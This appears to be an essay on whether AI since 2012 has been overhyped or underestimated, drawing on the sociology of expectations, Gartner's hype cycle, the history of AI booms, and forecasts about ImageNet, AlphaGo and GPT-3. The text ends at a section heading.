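# Does the Hype Framing Fit AI After 2012?

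## What hype means, and what happened in AI from 2012 to 2026

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or answering a question. It became a named discipline in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the United States, and its researchers have made large promises ever since. Bruce Buchanan, an early AI researcher, described its history as one of "fantasies, possibilities, demonstrations, and promises". *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) quotes him in support of a common view among scholars of technology, that promises drive AI forward and have often proved unrealistic. Since 2012 the field has also produced a series of results that fit this view less well. Whether "hype" still describes AI depends a good deal on how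 one defines the word.

### Hype and accurate anticipation

An expectation is a statement about what a technology will do, which other people can act on. Hype means claims about a technology that are stronger than the evidence at the time and that attract attention, money or policy. Accurate anticipation is a forecast that the evidence supported when it was made and that later proved correct.

Whether a claim was hype depends partly on the evidence available when it was made, so the outcome alone can't settle it. Suppose a builder who has fitted forty kitchens, nearly all of them in six weeks, quotes you six weeks for yours. Then a pipe bursts and the job takes ten. Her forecast was false, but it wasn't hype, because her record supported it. Suppose instead that a competitor who has never fitted a kitchen promises six weeks to get your deposit, and finishes on time by luck. His forecast was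 hype even though it came true, because he had no grounds for it and it got him the money.

In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Intemann (2022) defines hype as inappropriate exaggeration of a technology's benefits. She argues that there is no neutral standard for how much evidence is enough, and that what counts as inappropriate depends on the audience and the consequences of being wrong. Enthusiasm that is tolerable in a grant application, where experts can check it, may be hype in a speech to patients. One of her examples is hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that several heads of government praised as a treatment for COVID-19. Their praise was based on two early studies, each with fewer than forty patients and neither a randomised trial. Countries spent heavily on acquiring and testing the drug, and some people who needed it for lupus faced a shortage.

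A story can also be hype without containing a false sentence. Intemann describes a 2016 newspaper story about a stroke patient who walked again after taking part in a stem-cell trial. The story mentioned that the trial had eighteen patients and tested only for safety, but its headline and emphasis suggested that the treatment worked.

Intemann distinguishes hype from alarmism, which exaggerates danger. In AI the two are hard to separate, because the same claim can both attract and alarm people. Investors see the claim that a machine will soon do a lawyer's work as a promise, while lawyers see it as a threat, but the evidence for it is the same.

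### The sociology of expectations

The sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, examines how claims about a technology's future affect research, funding and policy, rather than primarily whether they are true. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the field's subject as the informal production and circulation of expectations, as distinct from formal foresight exercises. The field took shape in the early 2000s. Its scholars set up the Expectations Network in 2002, and Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) published an editorial on the field, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, in an innovation journal. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) explain that the analyst shifts from looking into the future to studying how people use ideas of the future in the present to raise money and coordinate work.

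The central idea is performativity, which means that a statement about the future can change that future. Brown and Michael mention Al Gore's phrase for the internet, the "information superhighway", which made one kind of network sound like the inevitable next step and so gave it momentum. In *The Future as Practice*, Alvial-Palavicino (2015) says that expectations help form whole technical fields. One proposed mechanism is the promise–requirement cycle, in which an accepted promise becomes a task that researchers and funders feel bound to carry out. A promise can still fail because the materials don't behave as hoped or the public isn't interested, and Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing the imagined future from what actually happens.

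They also point out that people tend to revise their earlier expectations to fit how things turned out, which matters for anyone scoring old forecasts. People also use remembered failures and successes as arguments about the next technology. Brown and Michael studied this in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, but it happens in AI too, as when some people dismiss a new system by referring to the 1980s.

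The field does start with a leaning towards seeing hype as exaggerated. The Expectations Network observes in its description of itself that early hypes are often "vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes", and it gives stem cells and nanotechnology as examples of new fields. That may be a fair generalisation about those fields, but for AI it is a hypothesis.

### The hype cycle

Business readers are more likely to know the hype cycle, a curve of expectations over time that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) describes its five stages. First, a new technology triggers interest. Press coverage and early successes then raise expectations to a peak, and failed projects lower them into the "trough of disillusionment". On the "slope of enlightenment", firms work out what the technology is good for, and on the "plateau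 of productivity", its use becomes routine. The hype cycle combines a bell-shaped curve of excitement with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off.

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report for Gartner's clients, called the hype cycle a "scorecard to separate hype from reality" and said it helps in deciding when to adopt a technology. van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, contrast this use of "hype" as a guide to investment with scholars' interest in the effects of expectations.

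The main objection is that a consultancy drew the curve and few technologies have come close to following it. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies. IEEE Spectrum's *Gartner to world peak hype for robocars* gives some examples. Wireless communication was halfway up the curve's first slope on Gartner's first chart in 1995, reached the peak in 2000 and then dropped off the chart because most homes and businesses already had it. Augmented reality was halfway up in 2005 and well past the peak by 2012, without having become an established technology. In August 2024, The Economist traced a set of breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth went all the way from excitement to despondency to wide adoption. It reckoned that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

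That last number should worry anyone who uses the curve to reassure a disappointed customer, since the drawing always ends on the plateau. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference paper, is one attempt to give the idea a firmer basis. It presents a simulation in which expectations, media attention and technical progress reinforce each other, and its preliminary runs produce an overshoot. This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that it is common, and the paper describes the empirical evidence as mixed.

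### Claims about capability, products and effects

The curve also has a single vertical axis for "expectations", and in AI people expect very different kinds of thing.

A capability claim is a claim that a system can perform a task under test conditions. For example, a match can settle the claim "This program can beat a top professional at the board game Go." More often, researchers settle capability claims with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems.

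A product claim is a claim that a system will work reliably for its users in ordinary conditions. One example is the claim that an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal over many steps and operates other software) will handle a company's customer enquiries. A good test score is relevant but not enough, because real customers ask odd questions, the company's records contain mistakes, and somebody has to pay for the errors.

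An effect claim is a claim about what a technology will do to jobs, output or society. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski list several that promoters make for AI, including that it will overcome the shortage of skilled workers. Even a product that works may fail to do that if firms are slow to buy it or don't reorganise work around it.

Separating the three kinds of claim resolves some apparent contradictions. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski call the promises of AI exaggerated and largely unsupported by evidence, but they also grant that AI systems keep improving and have already surpassed human abilities in many fields. These views are consistent because the first concerns AI's effects and the second its capabilities. They probably go too far in suggesting that predictions about effects can't be tested at all. A forecast with a number and a date can be tested, unlike a vague one such as "AI will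 transform care for the elderly."

In *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, a piece for The Economist about companies and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), Quagliotto describes the head of a San Francisco technology firm whose corporate clients keep telling him some version of "I've spent money on this. It's not happening." Here too, the complaints are evidence about products and reveal very little about whether the underlying systems had stopped improving.

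### Earlier booms and two winters

AI had been through booms before 2012. The Economist's *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* recounts that researchers in the mid-1950s hoped to build human-level intelligence within a few years, or a couple of decades at most. That optimism had faded by the 1970s. A second boom began in the 1980s, and its most ambitious promises also went unmet. After each boom, research funding dried up and the field's reputation suffered. People in the field call these slumps AI winters.

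Each winter had a technical side. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen connect the slump of the 1970s with a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised the neural networks of the time. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Those they criticised had a single layer of units. The boom of the 1980s was based instead on expert systems, which reasoned from facts and rules that engineers collected from human specialists. Collecting these facts and rules proved very hard.

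The standard picture of AI summers and winters is somewhat unreliable. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen gathered sixteen published drawings of AI's history and rescaled each to run from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest). The drawings show a winter between 1995 and 2010, but none marks the research boom in those years around the Semantic Web, a plan to make web pages readable by machines so that software agents could act on them. Because every rescaled drawing peaks at +10, the composite can't show whether one boom was bigger than another. It also records what people later drew, which may differ from what funders spent.

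The word "agents", which AI researchers used in the 1990s, has come back. In 1996 the computer scientist Hyacinth Nwana warned that an information-based organisation that didn't invest in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later he and a colleague wrote that the expectations had been too high. In December 2024 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted that agents would take over the logic of business software and that conventional business applications would probably "collapse". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, who compare these statements, don't conclude that Nadella must be wrong too. They point out that neural networks also went through several rounds of hype before their breakthrough in the 2010s.

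### From ImageNet to agents

That breakthrough came in 2012, in a contest that researchers had held yearly since 2010. Programs had to name the object in a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with many layers, an approach called deep learning. They trained it on about 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics chips made for video games. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

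The main events after that were these:

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself.
- June 2017: Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that made training on text much more efficient. Nearly all the later systems that write text build on it.
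- May 2020: The company OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model, which is a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. With a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could translate or answer questions without any further training for those tasks.
- November 2020: DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in an international contest, in many cases about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.
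- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a descendant of GPT-3 that it had tuned, with the help of human ratings, to hold a conversation. Anyone with a web browser could try it.
- March 2023: GPT-4 followed. It could take in pictures as well as text, and OpenAI reported passing marks on a range of professional and academic exams.
- September 2024: OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. It was much stronger than its predecessors in mathematics and programming.
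- July 2025: Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

By the autumn of 2026, attention had moved to agents built on such models. When Gartner (2026) introduced its latest hype cycle for AI on 1 October, it observed that concerns about generative AI had shifted from what the models can do to whether applications are reliable and earn back their cost. Its clients' debate had thus moved from capability claims to product claims.

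Almost everything on the list is a capability, and several items came earlier than many specialists had expected. The list isn't evidence that the products built on these systems worked, let alone of how they affected the economy. The question "was AI overhyped?" is therefore too broad to answer without specifying who made a forecast, what it predicted, and by when. The field's founders overestimated what machines would be able to do within a couple of decades, and in 1996 Nwana overestimated what agents would be worth to companies within a few years. Neither error is much evidence about the accuracy of a forecast that someone else made in 2015 about a different task.

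Gartner's own figures for AI agents include a forecast that can be tested. Gartner finds that 17 per cent of organisations have deployed agents and that more than 60 per cent expect to do so within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40 per cent of their agent projects by the end of 2027, because of cost, unclear value or poor control of risks. This forecast has an author, a subject and a deadline, so people can check in January 2028 whether it came true. Whether it was also well founded will depend on what Gartner knew in October 2026. Some executives may cancel projects because they read the forecast, which would make it slightly more likely to come true.

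## The case that AI is another round of overpromising

Many scholars of technology think optimistic statements about AI have shaped events since the 1950s, much as Gartner's forecast might, but with far more money at stake. In their view, people who want to build a new technology have to promise more than they can show, because modest proposals tend to lose to grand ones. The promise brings in money and staff. Promoters ask for more of both if the work fails, and use any success to support a bigger promise.

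Most people who hold this view accept that some AI works. They claim that promises about AI have repeatedly gone beyond the evidence, that the field gets its resources by making such promises, and that the boom since 2012 continues the pattern. In *Democracy versus innovation*, Pesch (2019) describes why audiences don't learn to discount the promises. A kept promise makes the next one look more legitimate. When a technology fails, its promoters blame a lack of money, too much legislation or a society that wasn't ready, which keeps their own credibility from being examined.

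### How a promise becomes a requirement

The main theory behind this view is the promise–requirement cycle. Van Lente (1993) argued in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology*, that promises turn into requirements at several connected levels. The highest level is a whole culture's faith in technology, which he illustrated with the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

In a hypothetical case, some chemists announce that a new membrane could make seawater drinkable at a tenth of today's cost. The problems they would have to solve, such as how to stop the membrane clogging, become an agenda for laboratories and conferences. A ministry then pays for a five-year programme. Nobody expects the chemists to sell anything during that time, so the money protects them from competition with desalination plants that already work. But they are now obliged to deliver what they had only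 said was possible, and the minister has told parliament to expect it. A neighbouring country, worried about falling behind, starts its own programme, which makes it harder for either country to stop. After five years the chemists have a membrane that lasts a week, so they apply for a second grant and promise a full-sized plant.

This can happen without anyone lying. The ministry couldn't have checked the claim first because, as van Lente later put it, "the only reliable way to validate the claim is to try to achieve it". Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes this line to explain how promises create obligations. Joly and Le Renard (2021) add that a promise coordinates people by making the technology look necessary, or at least highly desirable, and by aligning many participants' expectations.

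### Deep learning in the cycle

Deep learning fits these steps closely. The promise started with the ImageNet contest of 2012. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2023) point out in *Technologieversprechen Künstliche Intelligenz* that a promise has to connect with the state of research, or people will dismiss it as the fantasy of a few enthusiasts. The contest result made that connection, although it supported only a claim about the ability to label photographs. Garvey (2018) notes in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that by June 2016 a Washington Post headline was announcing that the "amazing" AI "we were promised" was "coming, finally".

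In 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that language models got better as they got larger, which made building larger models the obvious next task for laboratories. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) treats this finding and ChatGPT's later success as the visible proof that made bigger promises believable. Governments set goals too, and China's national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030.

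Investors put large sums into AI and, for a while, didn't press for quick returns. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) cites a figure of about $93.5 billion for private investment in AI in 2022, 18 times the 2013 level. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so revenue wasn't a priority in its first years. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with it.

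That money came with obligations. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI by a profit of at least $100 billion. This is a literal case of a promise turning into a requirement. In January 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, renewed the promise by asserting that the company knew how to build AGI. Three months later, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest funding round by a private technology start-up until then.

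So the cycle describes the boom well, but it would fit about as well if the evidence had justified all these promises, since sound promises also need an agenda and money. The fit shows that promises helped to organise the field. To show that the promises were hype, people who call AI hype also need a reason to expect promises to be exaggerated.

### Early enthusiasm and distant enthusiasts

One reason to expect overpromising is that the pressure to promise is greatest when a technology is new and there is little evidence of what it can do. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise* (Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues, 2020) sets out the main propositions of the work that Borup and colleagues brought together in 2006, then applies them to an AI project in a humanitarian organisation. When a technology is new, people have few results and must project from those. Brown and Michael argue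 that expectations matter most before a technology has shown any practical value, because investors have to keep paying in the meantime.

Distance from the laboratory can also raise expectations. A researcher knows about the experiments that failed, while an investor may see only the demonstration. Dandurand and colleagues observe that few people outside machine learning could describe in detail a convolutional neural network, the type of program that won the 2012 contest. Galanos describes this effect as "distance lends enchantment", a phrase from the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch.

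Dandurand and colleagues, who followed the humanitarian project for 18 months and conducted 11 formal interviews, argue that even technical specialists often misjudge what a technology will do in a field they don't know. These specialists underestimate how hard it is to move a system from a controlled setting to a messy one, and they have a strategic interest in sounding hopeful.

### Forty years of promises and threats

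Garvey makes the historical case for expecting oversized promises, covering American AI from 1956 to 1996. In the first major episode, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted in print in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music. They also claimed that machines that think, learn and create already existed. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell answered that it was their duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders.

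The US defence research agency ARPA then funded them and other AI pioneers at unprecedented levels for a decade. When the machines hadn't appeared by about 1970, ARPA began to cut the funding. Hans Moravec, a prominent AI scientist, later recalled that researchers had promised ARPA too much and delivered much less, but felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more.

Warnings about Japan served the same purpose in the second boom. In 1981 Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, gave a speech in Tokyo praising the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million Japanese programme in computing and AI. Back in the United States, he toured computer science departments to warn that the project endangered the country. His 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck called for a national response, although the Japanese project had no plans for commercial products. The United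 States set up a ten-year, $1 billion programme, and Europe committed $1.5 billion over five years. Garvey quotes a participant at a conference of the American programme who already considered it a success: "We've got the money." By the late 1980s this boom was failing as well.

Garvey's evidence consists of what people published at the time, oral histories and earlier books on the field. It leaves little doubt that leading researchers made these promises and mostly broke them. It is weaker evidence that the promises caused the funding. The Department of Defense had created ARPA in response to the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in 1957, so the agency had its own reasons to fund computing. There is more direct testimony for the 1980s. Feigenbaum said in an interview that his book had "a huge influence" in getting the American programme started, though he had an interest in believing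 this.

### What specialists admit about their promises

Galanos studied more recent behaviour by combining documents from the earlier booms with interviews of 25 AI specialists in the United Kingdom about the period from 2017 to 2019. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research by making people expect or fear more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funds, and some shaped their proposals to follow government priorities.

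I expect people to understate this habit, if anything, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that it exists. It is much weaker evidence of how much they exaggerate. A slightly optimistic grant application by a British academic is also very different from a claim that AI will transform the economy.

Galanos disagrees with part of the usual story, though. AI is a collection of techniques, many of which kept improving during the so-called winters, and the seasonal metaphor wrongly suggests that another winter must come. Galanos finds that hype tends to move between social groups instead of fading, as one group may lose interest while another takes up the subject, sometimes under a new name.

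### Why technical advance might not be enough

Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski argue that better technology does not by itself explain the AI boom after 2012. They accept that faster computers, more data and better methods were necessary, but people must decide whether to join or fund a technology before they know what it will do, so they base those decisions on expectations. They call AI a "promising technology", meaning that renewed promises about its special power to solve economic and social problems have driven each phase of its development. They think the hype since the 2010s is unprecedented, partly because of hopes that AI will help with the ecological crisis and partly because people now use AI software in daily life.

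Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski's best evidence comes from West Germany in the 1970s, where researchers were just starting to build their discipline while research funders in the United States and Britain were losing faith in AI. About thirty of the German researchers met in Bonn in February 1975 and agreed to circulate a newsletter. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski read its first issue as a statement of the German field's promise, and their interviewees said the foreign criticism hardly affected them. Researchers in all three countries could use much the same methods, so the state of the technology can't explain why their fortunes differed.

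That shows that promises and institutions can matter, but not how much of the boom since 2012 they explain. The German group was small and worked in a niche within computer science, a field the federal government was already funding, so it had less to lose from a scandal over broken promises. Neural networks are also an awkward case for the theory. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski note that the mathematical models behind them date from the 1940s, but researchers didn't use them widely until much later. A lack of data and computing power seems at least as likely to explain that delay as a lack of social support.

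The two sociologists used policy documents, websites, specialist publications, their own earlier research on digitalisation, and interviews with 16 experts from science and industry. They conducted the interviews between October 2021 and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### Deep hype

People can check the promises of ordinary hype once the promised date arrives. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promoters of AGI have largely escaped this problem. The paper's term for this is "deep hype", meaning long-lasting overpromising about the transformation of civilisation, with the date and details so uncertain that nobody can check the promises in the present.

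The paper describes nine kinds of uncertainty. Four are about AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each leaves room for large hopes and fears. Investors and officials have a reason to pay attention whether they think AGI might cure most diseases or might kill everyone.

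Belsunces Gonçalves cites public statements and documents by the leaders of AI companies and other advocates. The statements about what AGI means are persuasive evidence, since a definition based on profit has little to do with one based on human abilities. Belsunces Gonçalves also presents statements about dates as shifting timelines, but these are less persuasive because they come from different people and don't all concern the same thing. Two of these people, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, co-founded DeepMind. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028, and in June 2025 Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. That is a shift of about two years over fourteen years, and Legg's forecast can be checked because it includes a probability and a date.

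The paper also describes the feasibility of AGI as disputed but later treats AGI as technically infeasible, without evidence that would settle the dispute. The concept of deep hype is useful for promises that have no fixed meaning, but it shouldn't be applied to every forecast about AGI.

### Who gains and who pays

Many people who hold this view object not only to inaccurate promises but also to a small number of people making them while a large number bear the consequences. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists profit from vagueness because it keeps a wide range of investors interested, and that company leaders use both hopes and warnings to present themselves as the right people to control AI. Altman, for instance, has warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI and also co-founded Worldcoin, a business that offers proof of identity for a world full of AI. Talk of an arms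 race with China supports projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. Meanwhile, biased algorithms and AI's energy use receive less attention.

Thais is more concerned with researchers and the people who use their systems. One of her examples of AI hype is the Chinese company Baidu cheating on the ImageNet benchmark to get better figures for its marketing. She argues that when developers overstate what a system can do, customers, regulators and outside researchers have to find its faults, often without access to it. Patients and welfare claimants may be the first to suffer from its mistakes. It took outside researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, to reveal gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition.

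This concern applies even if the promises are true, because a company could deliver exactly what it promised and still leave the public with no say in whether they wanted it. Similarly, if someone profits from a forecast, that is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

### What one should expect after 2012

The holders rarely turn their view into dated predictions, but it does imply some things that one can check:

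- Promises with a date should mostly come true late, in part or not at all, and promoters should err towards optimism. Many results that arrived earlier than promoters or specialists had forecast would count against the view.
- Investors, officials and journalists should expect more than researchers do. It would be a problem for the view if researchers who worked on these systems kept being surprised by how good they were.
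- A disappointment should lead to a bigger promise, as Moravec described. If promoters responded by lowering their claims to match the evidence, this would be a point against it.
- A bust should follow the boom, if one accepts Garvey's generalisation that busts have always followed.

People who hold this view disagree about the last of these. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski saw no winter approaching in 2023, and Galanos rejects the metaphor altogether, so continued funding is evidence only against Garvey's generalisation, and it isn't yet strong evidence. As of 2026, fourteen years have passed since the 2012 ImageNet contest, about the same as the time between the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and the start of ARPA's cuts around 1970.

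Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski make one prediction of their own, that some of the promises and some of the fears about AI won't come true. This is almost certainly correct, but the same could be said of nearly any technology, so it doesn't help us decide whether AI is overhyped.

### Promises that changed their meaning

Proponents of this approach do mention some of AI's successes, despite the obvious objection that it ignores them. Dandurand and colleagues name Google's suggested email replies as a promise that AI delivered on, and Garvey acknowledges the breakthroughs in image recognition and Go. These examples don't settle whether the theory can explain promises that come true. The proponents' best answer to the objection is that many promises look kept only because people changed what the promises meant.

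Galanos gives the most detailed account of how this happened. The founders wanted machines that think as people do, but governments, armed forces and companies wanted something useful, and researchers who had exaggerated what they could do in the short term had to adapt. Over several decades, "artificial intelligence" came to include much more limited tools, such as programs that recommend products or recognise faces. Someone who now says that AI has arrived may be right about these tools, but the tools aren't what the founders promised. The original ambition is now called AGI, and people are making new promises about it.

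In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Garvey counts this as fulfilling the promise Simon and Newell had made forty years earlier, though it came thirty years late. Simon and Newell had also expected machines to handle, within a "visible future", the whole range of problems that human minds can, and had offered chess as one sign of this. Deep Blue, which IBM built specifically to play chess, did little to fulfil that broader promise.

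I think this answer is right about "AI" as a whole and about any promise vague enough to reinterpret later. It's much less convincing where the task and the test were fixed in advance. The rules of Go were the same before and after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and all the 2012 ImageNet entrants had to label the same test images.

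## The case that AI progress was underestimated

Machines became good at labelling photographs and playing Go sooner than most specialists had expected. Some people think that expecting too little of AI has been a more common mistake since 2012 than expecting too much, and that critics of hype have made confident claims of their own that failed, sometimes within months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches this conclusion by scoring forecasts, but people more often argue for it from a few well-known episodes.

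### The method that vision researchers had given up on

Nobody entered a deep-learning program in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and only the Toronto team did in 2012, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). The winning error rate was 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 the Toronto team won with 15.3 per cent using extra training photographs, and ImageNet's table lists its error rate without them as 16.4 per cent. The runner-up did no better than the previous year's winner, and the next two teams finished within a percentage point of the runner-up. The established methods had barely improved in a year, and the Toronto team beat them by ten points with an unfashionable one.

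When a computing journal reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* in 2017, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another neural-network researcher, because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. At the time, they said, most vision researchers thought that people had to design such systems by hand, and that a network would never learn the task just from being shown pictures labelled with what was in them. This account comes from the winners of the ImageNet competition, but the lists of entrants support it. Nobody attached a date or a probability to the assumption, so it's impossible to say exactly how wrong it was.

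The doubters had a reason, because neural networks with many layers had disappointed their advocates in the 1980s and many researchers had concluded that they were too difficult to train. The three winners explain that, in hindsight, the networks had needed far more labelled data and computation.

The experiments in their original paper also suggested that the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are graphics chips). The organisers recorded in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that most of the 2013 entrants used deep networks. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell to 6.7 per cent in 2014 and 3.57 per cent in 2015, below the error rate of about 5 per cent for a trained person. It was 2.25 per cent in 2017, when the organisers retired the task. The forecast was mostly right, although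 better network designs also contributed to the improvement.

### Go

In 2014 Go was the only classic board game of its type in which computers had no chance of beating the best players. A reporter asked Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he replied, adding that he didn't like to make predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made a similar prediction in 2007.

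According to Google DeepMind, AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, when it defeated Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. The company announced the win in January 2016. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's next opponent, had heard that the program was surprisingly strong, but AFP's *Game over?* (2016) quotes him as saying "I am confident that I can win at least this time". Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records that he initially expected to win in a landslide, but he lost 4–1 in March.

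Lee judged AlphaGo by its games against Fan Hui, in which Go experts had found mistakes. His confidence would have been reasonable if the program had not changed, but AlphaGo played tens of millions more games against itself in the five months between the matches.

Coulom's guess was about eight years too late, and Hsu's only about a year. Retellings have exaggerated the error. In December 2016, Engelking (2016) wrote in *Go, Go AlphaGo* that experts had thought "even 2030 would be a stretch", well after either man's date.

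### GPT-3 and the cranberry juice

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both longtime critics of deep learning, set out to show that GPT-3 wrote fluently without understanding much. They published six short stories that they had asked GPT-3 to continue. In one, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice and drink it. GPT-3 added "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers owns a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had him wear it to court. When asked where some clothes were after their owner had left them at the dry cleaner's, GPT-3 answered "I have a lot of clothes."

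Marcus and Davis concluded from these failures that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more". They wrote that using a hundred times more data than its predecessor helped "but only a bit", and that more data "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". One of the six stories, about a present that a boy already owns, came from a 1972 doctoral thesis, and they said it remained beyond the language technology of 2020.

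The magazine article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* also said that the system wouldn't bring true intelligence any closer.

The six stories were not a fair sample of what GPT-3 could do. Marcus and Davis acknowledged in their notes on the experiments that they had designed the questions to be difficult. They first tried the questions on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3 and dropped those it answered sensibly. A colleague ran the tests for them because OpenAI hadn't given them access. They also reported that GPT-3 got the cranberry juice right when they rewrote the story as a multiple-choice question, but objected that users can't know in advance which wording will work.

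The evidence on later models is informal. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, describes asking GPT-3 again about an absurd correlation between Donald Trump's tweets and unrelated events. GPT-3 had earlier made up rambling explanations involving krill and the oil price, but in March 2022 it answered every time that "There is no known reason for this correlation." The post treated this as possible evidence of cheating. A 2026 chatbot will normally continue the six stories sensibly, as anyone can check.

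### "Hitting a wall"

Marcus went further in March 2022, in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He gave several reasons to doubt that the gains OpenAI had reported from larger models would lead far:

- OpenAI's researchers had measured how well a model predicts words, which is different from comprehension.
- The pattern was an observation, like the long-running trend in computer chips, and could stop.
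- Recent studies of models larger than GPT-3 had found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.
- In a 2021 contest at the dungeon game NetHack, a program that followed hand-written rules had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

Marcus concluded that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He had already written in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and he traced that idea to something he wrote in 2012.

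ChatGPT appeared eight months after the Nautilus essay and GPT-4 a year after it. Progress on longer tasks then sped up. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams cites METR's finding that the horizon for a 50 per cent success rate on software tasks has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. The essay's prediction of a wall was therefore wrong about the near future.

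Marcus now reads his essay differently, telling Communications of the ACM that it was about why making models bigger wouldn't produce AGI. The essay does contain that argument, and its wording is more cautious than its title. But the claim that bigger models will never produce AGI has no deadline, so nothing that has happened since 2022 could refute it. Belsunces Gonçalves criticized promises of AGI for the same reason.

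Marcus also has a point about the sources of progress. Todd attributes it to four things: initial training on text, further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. Only the first resembles simply making GPT-3 bigger. But all four build on deep learning, which the title said was hitting a wall.

A year after the essay, on 8 March 2023, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors published an article in the New York Times about what chatbots could not do. They suggested that such a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. GPT-4 came out within a week, and current chatbots have no difficulty with the sentence. Williams cites the article as an example of irresponsible scepticism, which denies that AI can do things it already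 does or clearly soon will. The claim about the sentence deserves that criticism, but Chomsky's broader objection is that these programs don't explain how human language works. That objection is about linguistics, and it would stand even if a chatbot passed every test of comprehension.

### Caplan's exams

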